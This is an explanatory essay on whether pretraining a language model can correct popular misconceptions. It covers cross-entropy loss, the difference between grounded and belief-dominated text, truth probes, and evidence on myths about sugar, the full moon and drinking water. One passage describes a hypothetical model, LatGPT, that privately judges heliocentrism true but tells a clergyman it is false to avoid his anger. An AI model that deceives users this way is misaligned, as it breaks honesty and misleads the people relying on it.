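# Popular errors that no measurement in the training text can correct

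## How a model trained to predict text meets false beliefs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by predicting a vast body of writing, most of it from the web. That writing includes people's mistakes, such as the claim, repeated on many pages, that humans use only ten percent of their brains. People disagree about whether a program can learn from such text and end up with a more accurate picture of the world than the people who wrote it. Optimists point out that much of the text records facts, so a program has to capture something about those facts to predict it well. Skeptics, in arguments spread across several writers' work, reply that many popular errors about health, history, superstition and society concern matters that hardly anyone measures or records. In their view, nothing in the training text corrects those errors, apart from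 reasoning that this kind of training never rewards.

### Pretraining and its loss

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a neural network takes a sequence of tokens and estimates $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$, the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example "The Earth revolves around the ...", for which a good model assigns a high probability to "sun" and very low probabilities to unrelated words.

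Training compares the model's estimate of the next token with the token that follows in the document. The cross-entropy loss measures the mismatch. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the N predictions in the text.

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \log P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gives it a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the loss, then repeats this on more text, covering trillions of tokens in a modern run.

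The "actual token" in the formula is whatever the author wrote, whether or not it is true. Suppose that, of all the documents that bring up the brain in some particular way, 70 percent go on to say that we use a tenth of it and 30 percent say that we use all of it. If a model gives the popular figure a probability of $p$, its average loss at that point is $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$. This is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it is about 0.61. A model that gives the figure a probability of only 0.01 because it is false has an average loss of about 3.23. The percentages are invented, but whatever the percentages, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, given the context.

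Pretraining produces a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a model of the distribution of language in a large corpus, and adds that any real corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". A base model continues documents, so if it is given the first lines of a conspiracy blog, it will tend to write more of the same. Developers then shape how the model answers users through post-training, which is further training on demonstrations, human ratings or tasks with checkable answers. The paper points to several post-training methods that have reduced false output, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A sensible answer about the brain from a post-trained chatbot is therefore poor evidence of what pretraining achieves by itself, and the skeptic's argument is mainly about pretraining.

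### False answers that the training favors

Models produce falsehoods for more than one reason. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which presents a test built around popular misconceptions, also gives a simple example of another kind of error. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, answered "14812". The correct product is 152,643. GPT-3 made this error because it had learned multiplication badly, not because people on the web hold a false belief about the product. A model that predicts its training text better should make fewer such errors.

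A base model can get birthdays wrong without having learned a false belief from its training text. No pattern connects a stranger's name with a date, so the model can only have memorized the date or be guessing. Kalai and colleagues, whose proof assumes a training text with no errors, expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once.

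*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) reprints an exchange in which GPT-3, asked what percentage of the brain a human typically uses, replied that humans typically use 10 percent. This is an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because such answers are likely in its training text. Unlike the multiplication error, which comes from fitting the text poorly, this error comes from fitting it well. Lin and colleagues inferred that larger models, which fit their text more closely, should make fewer arithmetic errors and produce more imitative falsehoods.

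### Text that follows facts and text that follows beliefs

False beliefs affect some kinds of text more than others. If more patients arrived at a hospital on nights with a full moon, its table of nightly emergency admissions would show higher numbers on those dates, whatever the clerk believed about the moon. A nurse's forum post claiming that the full moon always brings chaos to the ward could easily read the same whether or not more patients arrived, because she wrote it from a belief she may have picked up from colleagues or from one memorable night.

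According to an English saying, rain on St Swithin's day, in mid-July, means forty more days of rain. If this were true, a weather station's log for late July would look different, but the wording of the saying would be the same.

Grounded text, such as instrument logs, clinical trial tables and birth registers, has content that depends causally on the fact it reports. Belief-dominated text depends instead on what its writers believe, whether true or false. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the words would change if the fact were different but everyone's beliefs stayed the same.

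Text that mostly reflects belief rather than measurement is often correct. For example, most people who write that Mongolia lies north of China are right even though they have never checked. How reliable a text is also depends on what it is used to find out. A nurse's post is decent evidence of what the nurse believed, and a hospital table that counts arrivals reliably may record somebody's guess about the cause of each visit.

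*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formalizes the belief-dominated case. An author has beliefs B and desires D, forms from them an intention I to communicate something, and writes an utterance U. A training corpus is a large sample of these utterances. The state of the world affects the text only through the observations that shaped B. Andreas calls this a simplification and says it leaves out, among other things, text that automated processes produce with no intention behind it, which includes server logs.

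Andreas also ran a small experiment with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A believes one set of propositions, type B believes a different set, and type O believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each containing ten propositions from a single unnamed author, and trained a small language model on them. Of the articles the model then produced, 31 percent fitted an A-type author, 33 percent a B-type author, and 36 percent only an O-type author. A simple linear classifier recovered the type of author from the model's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. The model had learned which type of author says what, but it could not have learned which of the two sets was true, because nothing in the articles depended on that.

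### The argument from prediction to the world

The optimist starts from the other sort of text. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting a text can be very hard even when writing it was easy. It asks the reader to imagine predicting the next word of everything on the internet, including a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a predictor is given the product first and has to factor it, which is hopeless for large primes.

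Yudkowsky's more ordinary examples are more relevant here. A scientist writing the results section of a paper copies down what the experiment showed, but a predictor that has read only the introduction and methods has to work out how the experiment would go. A news story reports what happened on a certain day, which perhaps no one could have predicted the day before. In both cases a better model of the world lowers the loss, and training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the level of the person who wrote the text. Yudkowsky borrows a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow". *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* also argues that the writer's level is not a ceiling, using the example of text written by doctors, who can look at the patient while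 the predictor has only the lines so far.

Yudkowsky extends this to mistakes. He says models are trained to predict human errors, which is different from being prone to them. An actress can know you well enough to play your mistakes on stage without being prone to them herself.

*The Limit of Language Models*, a forum post, argues that if X models Y and Y models Z, then X models Z. It concludes that GPT-3 models reality, since GPT-3 models language and language models reality. The post lists kinds of text that report on the world directly, such as timestamps and other measurements, log files, databases, experiment records, and research findings. One reader objected that the training text is "a babel of unreliable and contradictory opinions". Another replied that lots of text on the internet reports on an underlying reality, so learning to predict it favors whatever processes can learn the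 structure of that reality.

The argument seems right for text of that kind, with one reservation that commenters raised under Yudkowsky's post. We can infer little from the lowest possible loss about how close a particular network will come to it, so a network may have an incentive to predict the results of experiments and still be unable to do so.

The syllogism is weaker. Its evidence that language is a model of reality is that "dogs are mammals" appears in text more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are in fact mammals. But the immediate reason is that people believe dogs are mammals. Zoologists examined dogs, their conclusion spread, and people wrote down what they had heard. When a belief comes from observation, the frequency of a sentence is a fair guide to the fact. People also repeated and wrote down the claim about the brain, but it is false, so its frequency is misleading.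 The post partly concedes this in its caveats, which say that human text may fit a set of possible universes, of which ours is only one.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) compares next-token prediction to predictive coding, a neuroscience theory on which the brain organizes itself and builds a model of the world by constantly predicting its next sensory input. The essay calls the analogy close but not exact. It is reasonable for text like a weather log, which records measurements. But much of the text about the full moon depends almost entirely on what people believe about it, unlike the light that bounces off a tiger, which is the same whatever anyone believes about tigers.

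### An earlier doubt about imitation

In 2021, when GPT-3 was among the strongest models available, Evans and colleagues offered what they called "a speculative argument" that language modelling without modification is unlikely to produce truthful AI. They granted that it makes systems somewhat truthful by default. GPT-3 got 44 percent on a wide range of standardized tests, well above chance, and its confidence correlated fairly well with its accuracy (0.81). But they argued that because the training text contains many false statements by people, a model that gets better at its objective will produce false statements in the same contexts, and scaling up won't fix this. Among other modifications, they suggested adding sensor readings and databases to the text, which would give the model more grounding.

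That forecast was about raw imitation in the days of GPT-3, whereas developers now post-train their chatbots heavily. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed two open model families through pretraining itself. They prompted each saved version with claims that were obviously true or obviously false, then tested it on surprising truths and common misconceptions. The models jumped back and forth between tracking what is true and what merely sounds true, rather than drifting steadily towards popular error.

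Yudkowsky and Evans can both be right. A network might encode the truth about the brain in its weights and still output the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains when the prompt resembles pages where people say that. The harder question is whether pretraining would lead the network to learn the truth at all.

Representing truth can help a model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) sets up a toy world in which each training example contains two statements, both true or both corrupted. A model that infers from the first statement whether the example is true or corrupted can predict the second one better, so representing truth lowers the loss. However, the corrupted statements in that toy world are random noise, while popular errors are not random, because millions of people make the same one.

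Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, his 86-million-parameter model assigned 59 percent of the probability to the right solution, compared with the 50 percent expected from copying the frequencies in the text. When a single false rule generated all the errors for a type of problem, the figure was 48.8 percent. Krestnikov sums this up as "models compress text, not reality." However, the model slightly favored the right solution over another false rule, which spoiled only the first step of each derivation, so consistency doesn't fully explain the results. These were also tiny models doing algebra.

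A model needs to represent something like the weather to predict a weather log well, but it may need to represent only people's beliefs about the full moon to predict what they write about it. How does a model represent the world when the text it learns from is based only on a belief?

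## The skeptical argument and what it means for a belief to lack a grounded counterpart

If the training text on a subject reflects only what people believe, the skeptic expects a model to represent that belief and nothing more accurate. No single work seems to make the whole argument for this, but several make parts of it, and together they give an argument with four premises.

1. Many popular errors concern matters that people rarely measure.
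2. Where measurements exist, they rarely reach the training text.
3. Without grounded text on the matter, only reasoning from other knowledge could correct the error.
4. Pretraining does not reward that reasoning.

The conclusion is that on these matters a pretrained model will be no more truthful than its sources.

GPT-3 repeated the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck in an exchange that Evans and colleagues reprint. Nobody keeps records of how people fare in the seven years after they break a mirror, and if someone once did, those records are probably not on the web. A model could still work out from what it has learned about glass and about causes that breaking a mirror doesn't bring bad luck, but it can predict pages about the superstition without doing so.

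The source closest to the claims about reasoning is Owain Evans's *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a dialogue that he describes as quick takes with no new experiments. Evans suspects that a model answering without a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer) has not weighed the evidence. It combines many human answers from its training text, giving more weight to those that fit the context and, after post-training, those that resemble truthful sources. This can beat most individuals, much as an average of many forecasts can. But it mostly fails when nearly everyone shares a bias, and Evans doubts that the limited reasoning inside the network can produce a correct answer when everything the model retrieves is wrong. A model might also derive the right answer during training, while it compresses related facts, but he thinks this is somewhat unlikely for complex scientific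 questions.

Evans doesn't claim that popular errors go unmeasured, and he is fairly optimistic about models that reason before answering. *The Limit of Language Models* is also optimistic, but it comes closest to the skeptic's view on measurement when it concedes that it may be impossible, even in principle, to learn features of the universe that our recorded knowledge doesn't capture even implicitly. A fact that nobody has written down may still be captured implicitly if it follows from things that people have written down.

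*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* imagines LatGPT, a model that has absorbed the church's official positions from vast amounts of church text. Someone asks it about heliocentrism, the theory that the planets circle the Sun. One version of the model reasons that heliocentrism contradicts the Pope's announcements and answers that it is false. A truth-seeking version decides that astronomical observations are more reliable than the Pope and answers that heliocentrism might be true. As the skeptic would expect, LatGPT can correct its error only by reasoning. But it has observations to reason from, which a model judging the superstition about broken mirrors lacks. LatGPT also reasons in response to a question, while the skeptic's argument is about pretraining, when nobody is asking one.

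### What the loss does with a popular error

Suppose that 100 documents in a training corpus address whether emergency departments get more patients at full moon. Ninety answer yes and ten answer no, and we assume that no is correct. We can calculate the average loss as we did for the claim about the brain.

A model that gives the false answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.33 nats per answer (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that gives the truth a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 2.08 nats, more than six times as much. Training will therefore push the model towards the false answer, "yes", until it gives that answer a probability of 0.9.

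These figures are the penalty for predicting the truth. Knowing the truth doesn't by itself raise the loss. A network that had worked out the facts about the moon, but still gave "yes" a probability of 0.9 in these documents, would have the same loss of 0.33 as one that hadn't. But the knowledge doesn't lower the loss either, and it takes up room in the network, which is a problem for the optimist. Wen and colleagues suggest that the more general mechanisms in a network compete for limited capacity with shallow ones learned early in training, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which win. If so, a mechanism for working out the truth about the moon would need to help the network predict some other text.

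"No more truthful than its sources" also slightly overstates the model's accuracy. If the model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, it will be right 10 percent of the time, as often as the documents are. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will never be right. When mistakes are scattered, however, the model can be more accurate than its sources. If 40 documents give the right answer and the other 60 divide evenly among six wrong ones, the most probable answer is right. The conclusion therefore requires a shared error, meaning that many sources give the same wrong answer.

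Suppose the corpus also contains 100 hospital tables. Each ends with a line stating whether nights with a full moon were busier, and for simplicity the answer is always no. A model that couldn't distinguish tables from forum posts would be trained on 90 yeses and 110 noes. Its lowest possible average loss would be about 0.69, which it would reach by giving "no" a probability of 0.55 everywhere. A model that can distinguish them gives "no" nearly all the probability in tables and still gives "yes" 0.9 in posts, so its average loss over the 200 documents is about 0.16.

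Language models can easily tell a table from a forum post, so training will favor a model that treats them differently. Such a model learns the fact for the tables but still repeats the popular belief in a chat that reads like the posts. Real hospital tables mostly contain numbers and have no helpful last line, so the model would have to learn from the numbers that the phase of the moon doesn't help predict them. It would still repeat the popular belief when predicting forum posts.

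### Representing the truth and stating it

Like the model in the example, one version of LatGPT represents a fact that it doesn't state in conversation. It reasons that heliocentrism is probably correct, but that the user is a clergyman who will get angry, so it answers that heliocentrism is false. The version that trusts the Pope gives the same answer. The first version needs a reason to be candid and the second needs to learn some astronomy, but we could not tell them apart from their answers alone.

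Evans and colleagues draw a related distinction between truthful systems, whose statements are true, and honest systems, whose statements match what they believe. The version that trusts the Pope is honest but not truthful, and the version that worries about the clergyman is neither. A base model that repeats the belief about the moon needn't be hiding anything, since it is only continuing the text it was given.

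The skeptic's argument has to be about what a model represents. If it were only about what a model states, the premises about measurement would be irrelevant, because the model in the example gives the false answer in chat with or without the tables. The absence of tables can only explain why the network has no better information to use in other contexts. This distinction is important for post-training, because developers may be able to get a model to state in conversation a fact it already represents, but a fact it doesn't represent has to come from the post-training itself or from reasoning when the model answers. The skeptic should therefore conclude that, on these matters, pretraining gives a model a picture of the world no more accurate than its sources' beliefs, and that its false statements result from this.

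It is hard to find out what a network represents. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared two methods for doing so on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are now old and small models. One method was to query the model by looking at the probability it gave to an answer. The other was to train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the network's internal state whether an answer is correct. In the paper's illustration, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether Sting, once the singer of the band the Police, is a police officer, while a probe favors "no".

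The probes were more accurate on all three sets of questions. For GPT-J, the gap was less than one percentage point on general yes-or-no questions and about twenty on a set of true and false claims, where the probe got 71.0 percent right and the direct answers 50.4 percent. Much of the advantage came from calibration, meaning that the probes' confidence matched how often they were right. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only on the true and false claims, and the probes made many errors there too. The probes had also been trained on labeled examples, which the models had not, so the gap does not by itself show that the models encoded correct answers they failed to give. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its direct answers beat the probe on two of the three sets.

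Popular errors also make probing difficult because a person has to label the training examples as true or false. If that person shares the error, the probe will learn to detect what people believe rather than what is true. Even a good probe shows only that some information is present in the network, not that the network uses it.

Some evidence suggests that networks do use information of this kind. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* cites earlier work in which researchers nudged a model towards truthful completions by altering the part of its internal state that tracks truth. It also notes that the encoding is most reliable for simple facts that come up often, and that it can shift when a sentence contains a negation. This second limit calls for caution with popular errors, because the truth about them is usually stated as a denial.

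The jumps that Wen and colleagues saw during pretraining suggest that a model can favor a claim that merely sounds right over even a well-measured fact. One of their surprising truths, which astronomers established by measurement, is that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Meanwhile, the models' accuracy on ordinary knowledge questions stayed stable. Both results would make sense if the models contained the facts throughout and used them only some of the time, although the experiment didn't check that for each claim.

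### Whether pretraining aims at truth

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give a philosophical reason to doubt that pretraining makes truth the standard for anything inside a model. They grant, at least for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, but they argue that this is not enough for belief, because different states have different standards of correctness. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas someone who only imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't.

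On this view, the function of the states inside a pretrained model is to help predict the next token. Whether a state is defective depends on whether it leads to the right probabilities, not on whether it represents the world correctly. Hofweber and colleagues apply this even to a model that has built a detailed picture of the world in order to predict text. If an inaccurate but simpler picture predicts the text best, it is the right picture for that purpose. For example, a picture in which full moons fill hospital wards might predict forum posts about the moon very well.

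They allow exceptions when developers use human ratings that reward true answers, connect a model to a camera, or deliberately select text for its truth. Text that merely happens to be true wouldn't count. They also question some of these exceptions, since raters reward what they believe to be true and a camera shows only how things look. The doubt about raters seems serious for popular errors, because a rater who has always heard that the full moon brings chaos may well reward a model for agreeing.

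Their remarks on consistency bear on the skeptic's claim about reasoning. They argue that people should avoid contradictory beliefs because people learn from a world without contradictions. Web text contains many contradictions, so it would be odd to demand consistency of a model whose task is to capture that text. In the moon example, the network can keep both the hospitals' result and the forum's belief, and reconciling them would not lower its loss on either.

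Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a proposition $p$. They ask "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways to assent, $as(p)$, and all the ways to dissent, $ds(p)$. The strength of belief, or credence, is

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model gives 63 percent probability to assent, 7 percent to dissent and 30 percent to evasions or changes of subject, its credence is calculated by leaving out the 30 percent, which gives 0.63/0.70, or 0.9. Proponents of this measure call it "revealed belief" and point out that it won't work for models that can lie. For the same reason, it can't settle the skeptic's question. If a model gives one answer in tables and another in chat, its score will depend on which of the two the question resembles.

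*Still no lie detector for LLMs* disputes this kind of argument, holding that some arguments against belief in language models depend on a philosophical mistake. It argues that we should expect systems to track the truth in many contexts to accomplish other goals, and that whether they have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hofweber and colleagues agree that a true picture of the world will probably help a model predict text. They deny only that this makes truth the standard. For popular errors, the question is whether tracking the truth helps predict the text in question, as it clearly does with a weather log. We can answer that without settling what counts as a belief.

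A model also has to keep facts apart from beliefs to predict a lot of fiction. If a character sets off for a shop she thinks is open, and the narrator has mentioned that it is shut, a good predictor will expect her to find the door locked. The locked door then appears in the text, but a person who breaks a mirror and has seven ordinary years rarely writes about it, so the model usually has no corresponding line to predict.

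### Grounded counterparts and their grades

To test the argument on actual errors, we need to say exactly when a belief lacks measurements in the relevant sense. A popular belief has a grounded counterpart if the training corpus contains grounded text that bears on the same question and would read differently if the belief were true. In symbols, let $p$ be the belief, $b$ everything that people think about the matter, and $t$ the text. Then $t$ can be a counterpart only if

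$$P(t \mid p, b) \neq P(t \mid \text{not } p, b)$$

We hold $b$ fixed to exclude text that merely passes the belief on, such as the nurse's post about the full moon. The text must also be in the corpus, since a model can't learn from a ledger stored in a hospital basement. And it must bear on the right question. A count of admissions doesn't show whether the patients admitted were more agitated than usual.

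The larger the effect people believe in, the more differently the text would read if they were right. Suppose a hospital admits 200 emergency patients on an average night, with random variation of about 14 either way. If the full moon brought 30 percent more patients, the extra 60 would stand out on a single night. If it brought 1 percent more, the extra two would be indistinguishable from random variation, and it would take records of about 200 full moons, or sixteen years, for the effect to be twice its margin of random error. A year of tables is therefore a good counterpart to the belief that full moons bring chaos, but a poor one to the belief that they make a slight difference.

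Beliefs differ in how much the corpus offers against them, and it is useful to separate four grades.

| Grade | What the corpus contains | Example | What a model would still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct record | A measurement of the thing in question | A trial table comparing children's behavior after sugar and after a placebo | Connect the table with the popular claim |
| Indirect record | Measurements that answer the question only in combination | Nightly admissions and a lunar calendar | Combine the measurements, then connect the result with the claim |
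| Corrective testimony only | Text that denies the belief, without a record of the fact | An article calling the mirror superstition nonsense | Give the denial more weight than the belief |
| Nothing | Only text that repeats the belief or takes it for granted | A local saying that nobody has disputed in writing | Work out the answer from general knowledge |

A belief can become better or worse grounded as the corpus changes. Evans and colleagues contrast a car's average fuel consumption, which is easy to verify, with the claim that COVID-19 is airborne, which was harder to verify in mid-2020. Text collected then had far fewer measurements bearing on that claim than text collected a few years later.

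The grades also reveal a gap in the argument. The skeptic claims that without grounded text only reasoning could correct an error, but corrective testimony could too, such as the ten documents that answered "no" in the loss example. A model that had learned to rely on those ten over the other ninety would be right about the moon without having seen any tables or reasoned about the moon. The skeptic therefore has to add that pretraining gives a model no reason to rely on the ten. Otherwise the argument covers only errors that nobody has contradicted in writing, and there can't be many famous ones.

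### Hard cases

Some records that look like measurements also contain a good deal of belief. A clinical note may give a temperature read from a thermometer and, a few lines later, list a penicillin allergy that may go back to a childhood rash a parent blamed on the drug. Many patients with this entry tolerate penicillin when an allergist tests them. The entry is grounded text about what somebody once told a doctor. As evidence of whether the patient is allergic, it is closer to the nurse's post, and the allergist's result is the grounded text. The definition therefore has to apply to a particular line and question.

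Beliefs can also affect which measurements are made. If doctors think a disease is rare in women, they will test fewer women for it. Disease registers will then show fewer cases among women, even if every recorded result is accurate.

Estimates of kidney function are harder to classify because the equation used to calculate them can include the belief. Laboratories usually calculate the estimate from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, and facts about the patient. An equation published in 2009 and adopted by many American laboratories multiplied the result by 1.159 if the record listed the patient as Black. This raised an estimate of 55 to 64, and doctors may diagnose chronic kidney disease when the estimate is below 60. In 2021 an American task force recommended an equation without race.

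The researchers had fitted that factor to measured kidney function in their study participants, so it did not come from prejudice alone. But estimates from the 2009 equation, however many there are, can't show whether Black patients really have better kidney function than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. They will show the same 15.9 percent difference whatever the patients' actual kidney function is. The estimates are therefore not a grounded counterpart for this question, even though they look like an instrument log. Direct measurements, in which a clinician tracks how fast the kidneys clear an injected substance, would be one.

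Police figures depend on how many burglaries occur, but also on other things, such as how many victims report them. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries one year and 900 the next, while the share that victims report rises from 60 to 75 percent. The police record 600 burglaries in the first year and 675 in the second, so the figures rise by 12.5 percent while burglary falls by 10 percent. A mistaken popular belief that burglary is rising could itself increase reporting, if worried people are more likely to call the police, and the higher figures would then seem to support the belief.

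Police burglary figures meet the definition, because they would be lower if there were fewer burglaries and people reported them at the same rate. But unlike a thermometer reading, they would often also change if people's beliefs changed and the fact did not. Text that depends on both the fact and people's beliefs about it is a contaminated record. It can correct a popular error only if the corpus also contains something that separates the two influences, such as a household survey that covers both reported and unreported burglaries. A model would then have to combine the survey with the figures, so the record is indirect at best.

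Effects that do not exist raise a different problem, because they leave no record of their own. The definition can still handle them, since it compares the text with how it would read if the belief were true. If the full moon increased hospital admissions, for example, nightly counts would rise around that phase. Hospital staff record admissions without thinking about the moon, but anyone can work out its phase from the date, so their table shows that the rise is missing. Registers of births, marriages and deaths provide the same kind of evidence against many claims about star signs.

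Measurements can correct a belief about cause and effect only if somebody has recorded both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Nobody has recorded the cause for the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Insurers and hospitals have plenty of data on misfortune, but none of it shows who had broken a mirror in the previous seven years. "Bad luck" is also so vague that it would be hard to say which misfortunes to count.

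## Whether popular errors concern things nobody measures

The superstition about broken mirrors fits the skeptic's first premise, that many popular errors concern matters people rarely measure. But many other famous errors concern things researchers have measured. They have controlled children's diets for weeks to see whether sugar makes children hyperactive, and they have compared tens of thousands of hospital visits with the phase of the moon.

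### Sugar and hyperactivity

The most careful test of the belief about sugar is *Effects of diets high in sucrose or aspartame* (1994). Researchers recruited 25 preschool children and 23 children aged six to ten whose parents described them as sensitive to sugar. Each child followed three diets for three weeks each. One was high in sucrose (table sugar). The other two were low in sucrose and artificially sweetened, one with aspartame and the other with saccharin, the placebo. The trial was double-blind, so neither the families nor the people assessing the children knew which diet was which. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Evidence of ‘Sugar High’ in Children Found*, the researchers prepared all the children's and their families' food for the nine weeks.

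The preschoolers ate an average of 5.6 grams of sugar per kilogram of body weight a day on the sucrose diet, which is about 90 grams, or more than twenty teaspoons, for a child weighing 16 kilograms. The supposedly sensitive children showed no significant difference among the diets on any of 39 measures of behavior and thinking. The preschoolers showed differences on 4 of 31 measures, with no consistent pattern. Chance alone would produce one or two such differences at the usual 5 percent threshold, so four is a little high but weak evidence of an effect.

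*The effect of sugar on behavior or cognition in children* (1995) pooled 23 studies that compared sugar with an artificial sweetener in the same children, without the children, parents or staff knowing which was which. Across 14 kinds of outcome, the average effects ran from −0.14 for direct observations of behavior to +0.30 for academic tests, on a scale where zero means no difference. The margin of error for each included zero. The pooled studies could not rule out a small effect, or an effect on some subset of children.

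Parents' own observations are a poor check on this belief. In *Effects of sugar ingestion expectancies on mother-child interactions* (1994), researchers gave aspartame to 35 boys whose mothers called them sensitive to sugar, but told some of the mothers that their sons had received a large dose of sugar. Those mothers rated their sons as significantly more hyperactive than the other mothers rated theirs. Videotapes showed that they also stayed physically closer to their sons and tended to criticize them more. A mother's account of a birthday party may therefore be belief-dominated text even though she was there.

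*Nutritional Criminology* objects that the sugar industry paid for some of this research and that an artificial sweetener is a doubtful placebo. If aspartame disturbs children's behavior, sugar could look harmless by comparison. The saccharin diet in the 1994 trial only partly answers this objection, because saccharin might have its own effects. Weekly assessments like those in that trial could also easily miss an effect that passes within an hour or two. In *Behavioral effects of sucrose on preschool children*, children did worse on structured tasks and behaved less appropriately in free play after a sugary drink, especially 45 to 60 minutes later. The researchers called the effect subtle.

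*Sugar-sweetened beverage consumption and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder symptoms in children and adolescents* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combined nine observational studies covering 461,109 children. Those who drank more sugary drinks had 23 percent higher odds of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or related symptoms. But seven of the nine studies looked at a single point in time, so they can't show whether the drinks came before the symptoms. All nine relied on parents or children to report how much the children drank, and Shi and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Experiments don't settle whether the drinks cause the symptoms, because most of those that change children's diets change several things at once, as *Dietary Carbohydrates and ADHD Symptoms* notes.

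These newer studies examine whether drinking soft drinks for years is associated with a diagnosis, whereas the popular belief is that cake at a party makes children run wild. Researchers have tested that belief directly, and if sugar has such an effect, it is much smaller than parents think.

### Medical beliefs, refuted and merely unproved

Vreeman and Carroll (2007), in *Medical myths*, looked for errors that doctors share with the public. They listed medical beliefs that they had heard people endorse several times and had thought were, or might be, true. They then picked seven and searched Google and Medline, a database of medical research, for evidence. They told the newspaper Sun Journal that every doctor they asked believed at least one of the seven.

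They concluded that the beliefs range "from unproved to untrue". The difference matters for the skeptic's premise, since a belief can be unproved simply because nobody has looked for evidence.

The belief that shaved hair grows back faster or thicker is false. A clinical trial found that shaving had no effect on hair growth as early as 1928, and later studies found the same. There is even more evidence against the claim that we use only ten percent of our brains. Damage to almost any part of the brain has lasting effects, and neither brain scans nor recordings from single neurons have found an unused ninety percent.

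The belief that mobile phones seriously disrupt hospital equipment is closer to an exaggeration. Early British studies found that phones interfered with 4 percent of devices, and only from less than a meter away. In 2005, researchers at the Mayo Clinic ran 510 tests with six phones and 16 medical devices and found clinically important interference in 1.2 percent. Two years later, another team used phones normally in 75 treatment rooms and found none in 300 tests.

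The evidence on the other beliefs is less direct. People say that turkey makes them sleepy because it contains tryptophan, an amino acid that can cause drowsiness. Chemists have measured the tryptophan in turkey and found about as much as in chicken or minced beef. Vreeman and Carroll cite no experiment in which people reported how sleepy they felt after eating turkey one day and chicken the next, so a reader has to infer turkey's effect on sleepiness from its tryptophan content.

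They dispute the belief that hair and nails keep growing after death by quoting William Maples, a forensic anthropologist, who calls it "pure moonshine". They add that growth needs hormonal regulation, which stops after death, and that skin shrinks as it dries, which makes nails look longer. The explanation is convincing, but they report no measurements of hair or nails on dead bodies.

Vreeman and Carroll's case that reading in dim light does no harm also rests largely on testimony. They cite educational material from ophthalmologists and "hundreds of online expert opinions." One review of the research on nearsightedness leaned toward the view that it does harm, because nearsightedness is more common among people with more education. Vreeman and Carroll reply that people once read by candlelight, yet nearsightedness has become more common since. None of this evidence compares the eyes of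 people who read for years in poor light with those of otherwise similar people who read in good light.

The advice to drink at least eight glasses of water a day is harder to classify. It probably comes from a 1945 recommendation by the U.S. Food and Nutrition Board of one milliliter of water per calorie. *Water Researchers Do Not Have a Strategic Plan for Gathering Evidence* calculates that this comes to two liters for someone who uses 2,000 calories a day, or roughly eight eight-ounce glasses. People seem to have forgotten that the figure covered water from all sources, and that the Board said most of it was already in food.

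For *"Drink at least eight glasses of water a day." Really?* (2002), Heinz Valtin searched the literature and consulted nutritionists who specialize in thirst, but found no study that supported the advice. He did find surveys of what thousands of apparently healthy adults ate and drank, which suggested that people do well on less. Valtin limited his conclusion to healthy, mostly sedentary adults in a temperate climate. Because it is hard to prove that no evidence exists, he asked readers to send him any he had missed.

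Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in human water turnover associated with environmental and lifestyle factors*, have since measured water use far more precisely, in 5,604 people aged from eight days to 96 years. Participants drank water containing traceable isotopes, and how quickly they lost these in their urine showed how much water their bodies replaced each day. Barncard (2022), in *Stop counting cups. There’s an ocean of difference in our water needs*, reports daily averages of one to six liters. The expected figure is about 3.2 liters for a moderately active 20-year-old man who weighs 70 kilograms and lives somewhere cool and prosperous.

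The 3.2 liters include water from food, and they measure how much water such a man uses rather than how much he needs. So they don't show that eight glasses, which come to 1.9 liters, are too few. To find out how much he needs, researchers have to change how much people drink and see what happens. *Outcomes in Randomized Clinical Trials Testing Changes in Daily Water Intake* (2024) found just 18 such randomized trials. In some of them, extra water helped people lose weight, and it prevented about 15 kidney-stone events per 100 participants over five years.

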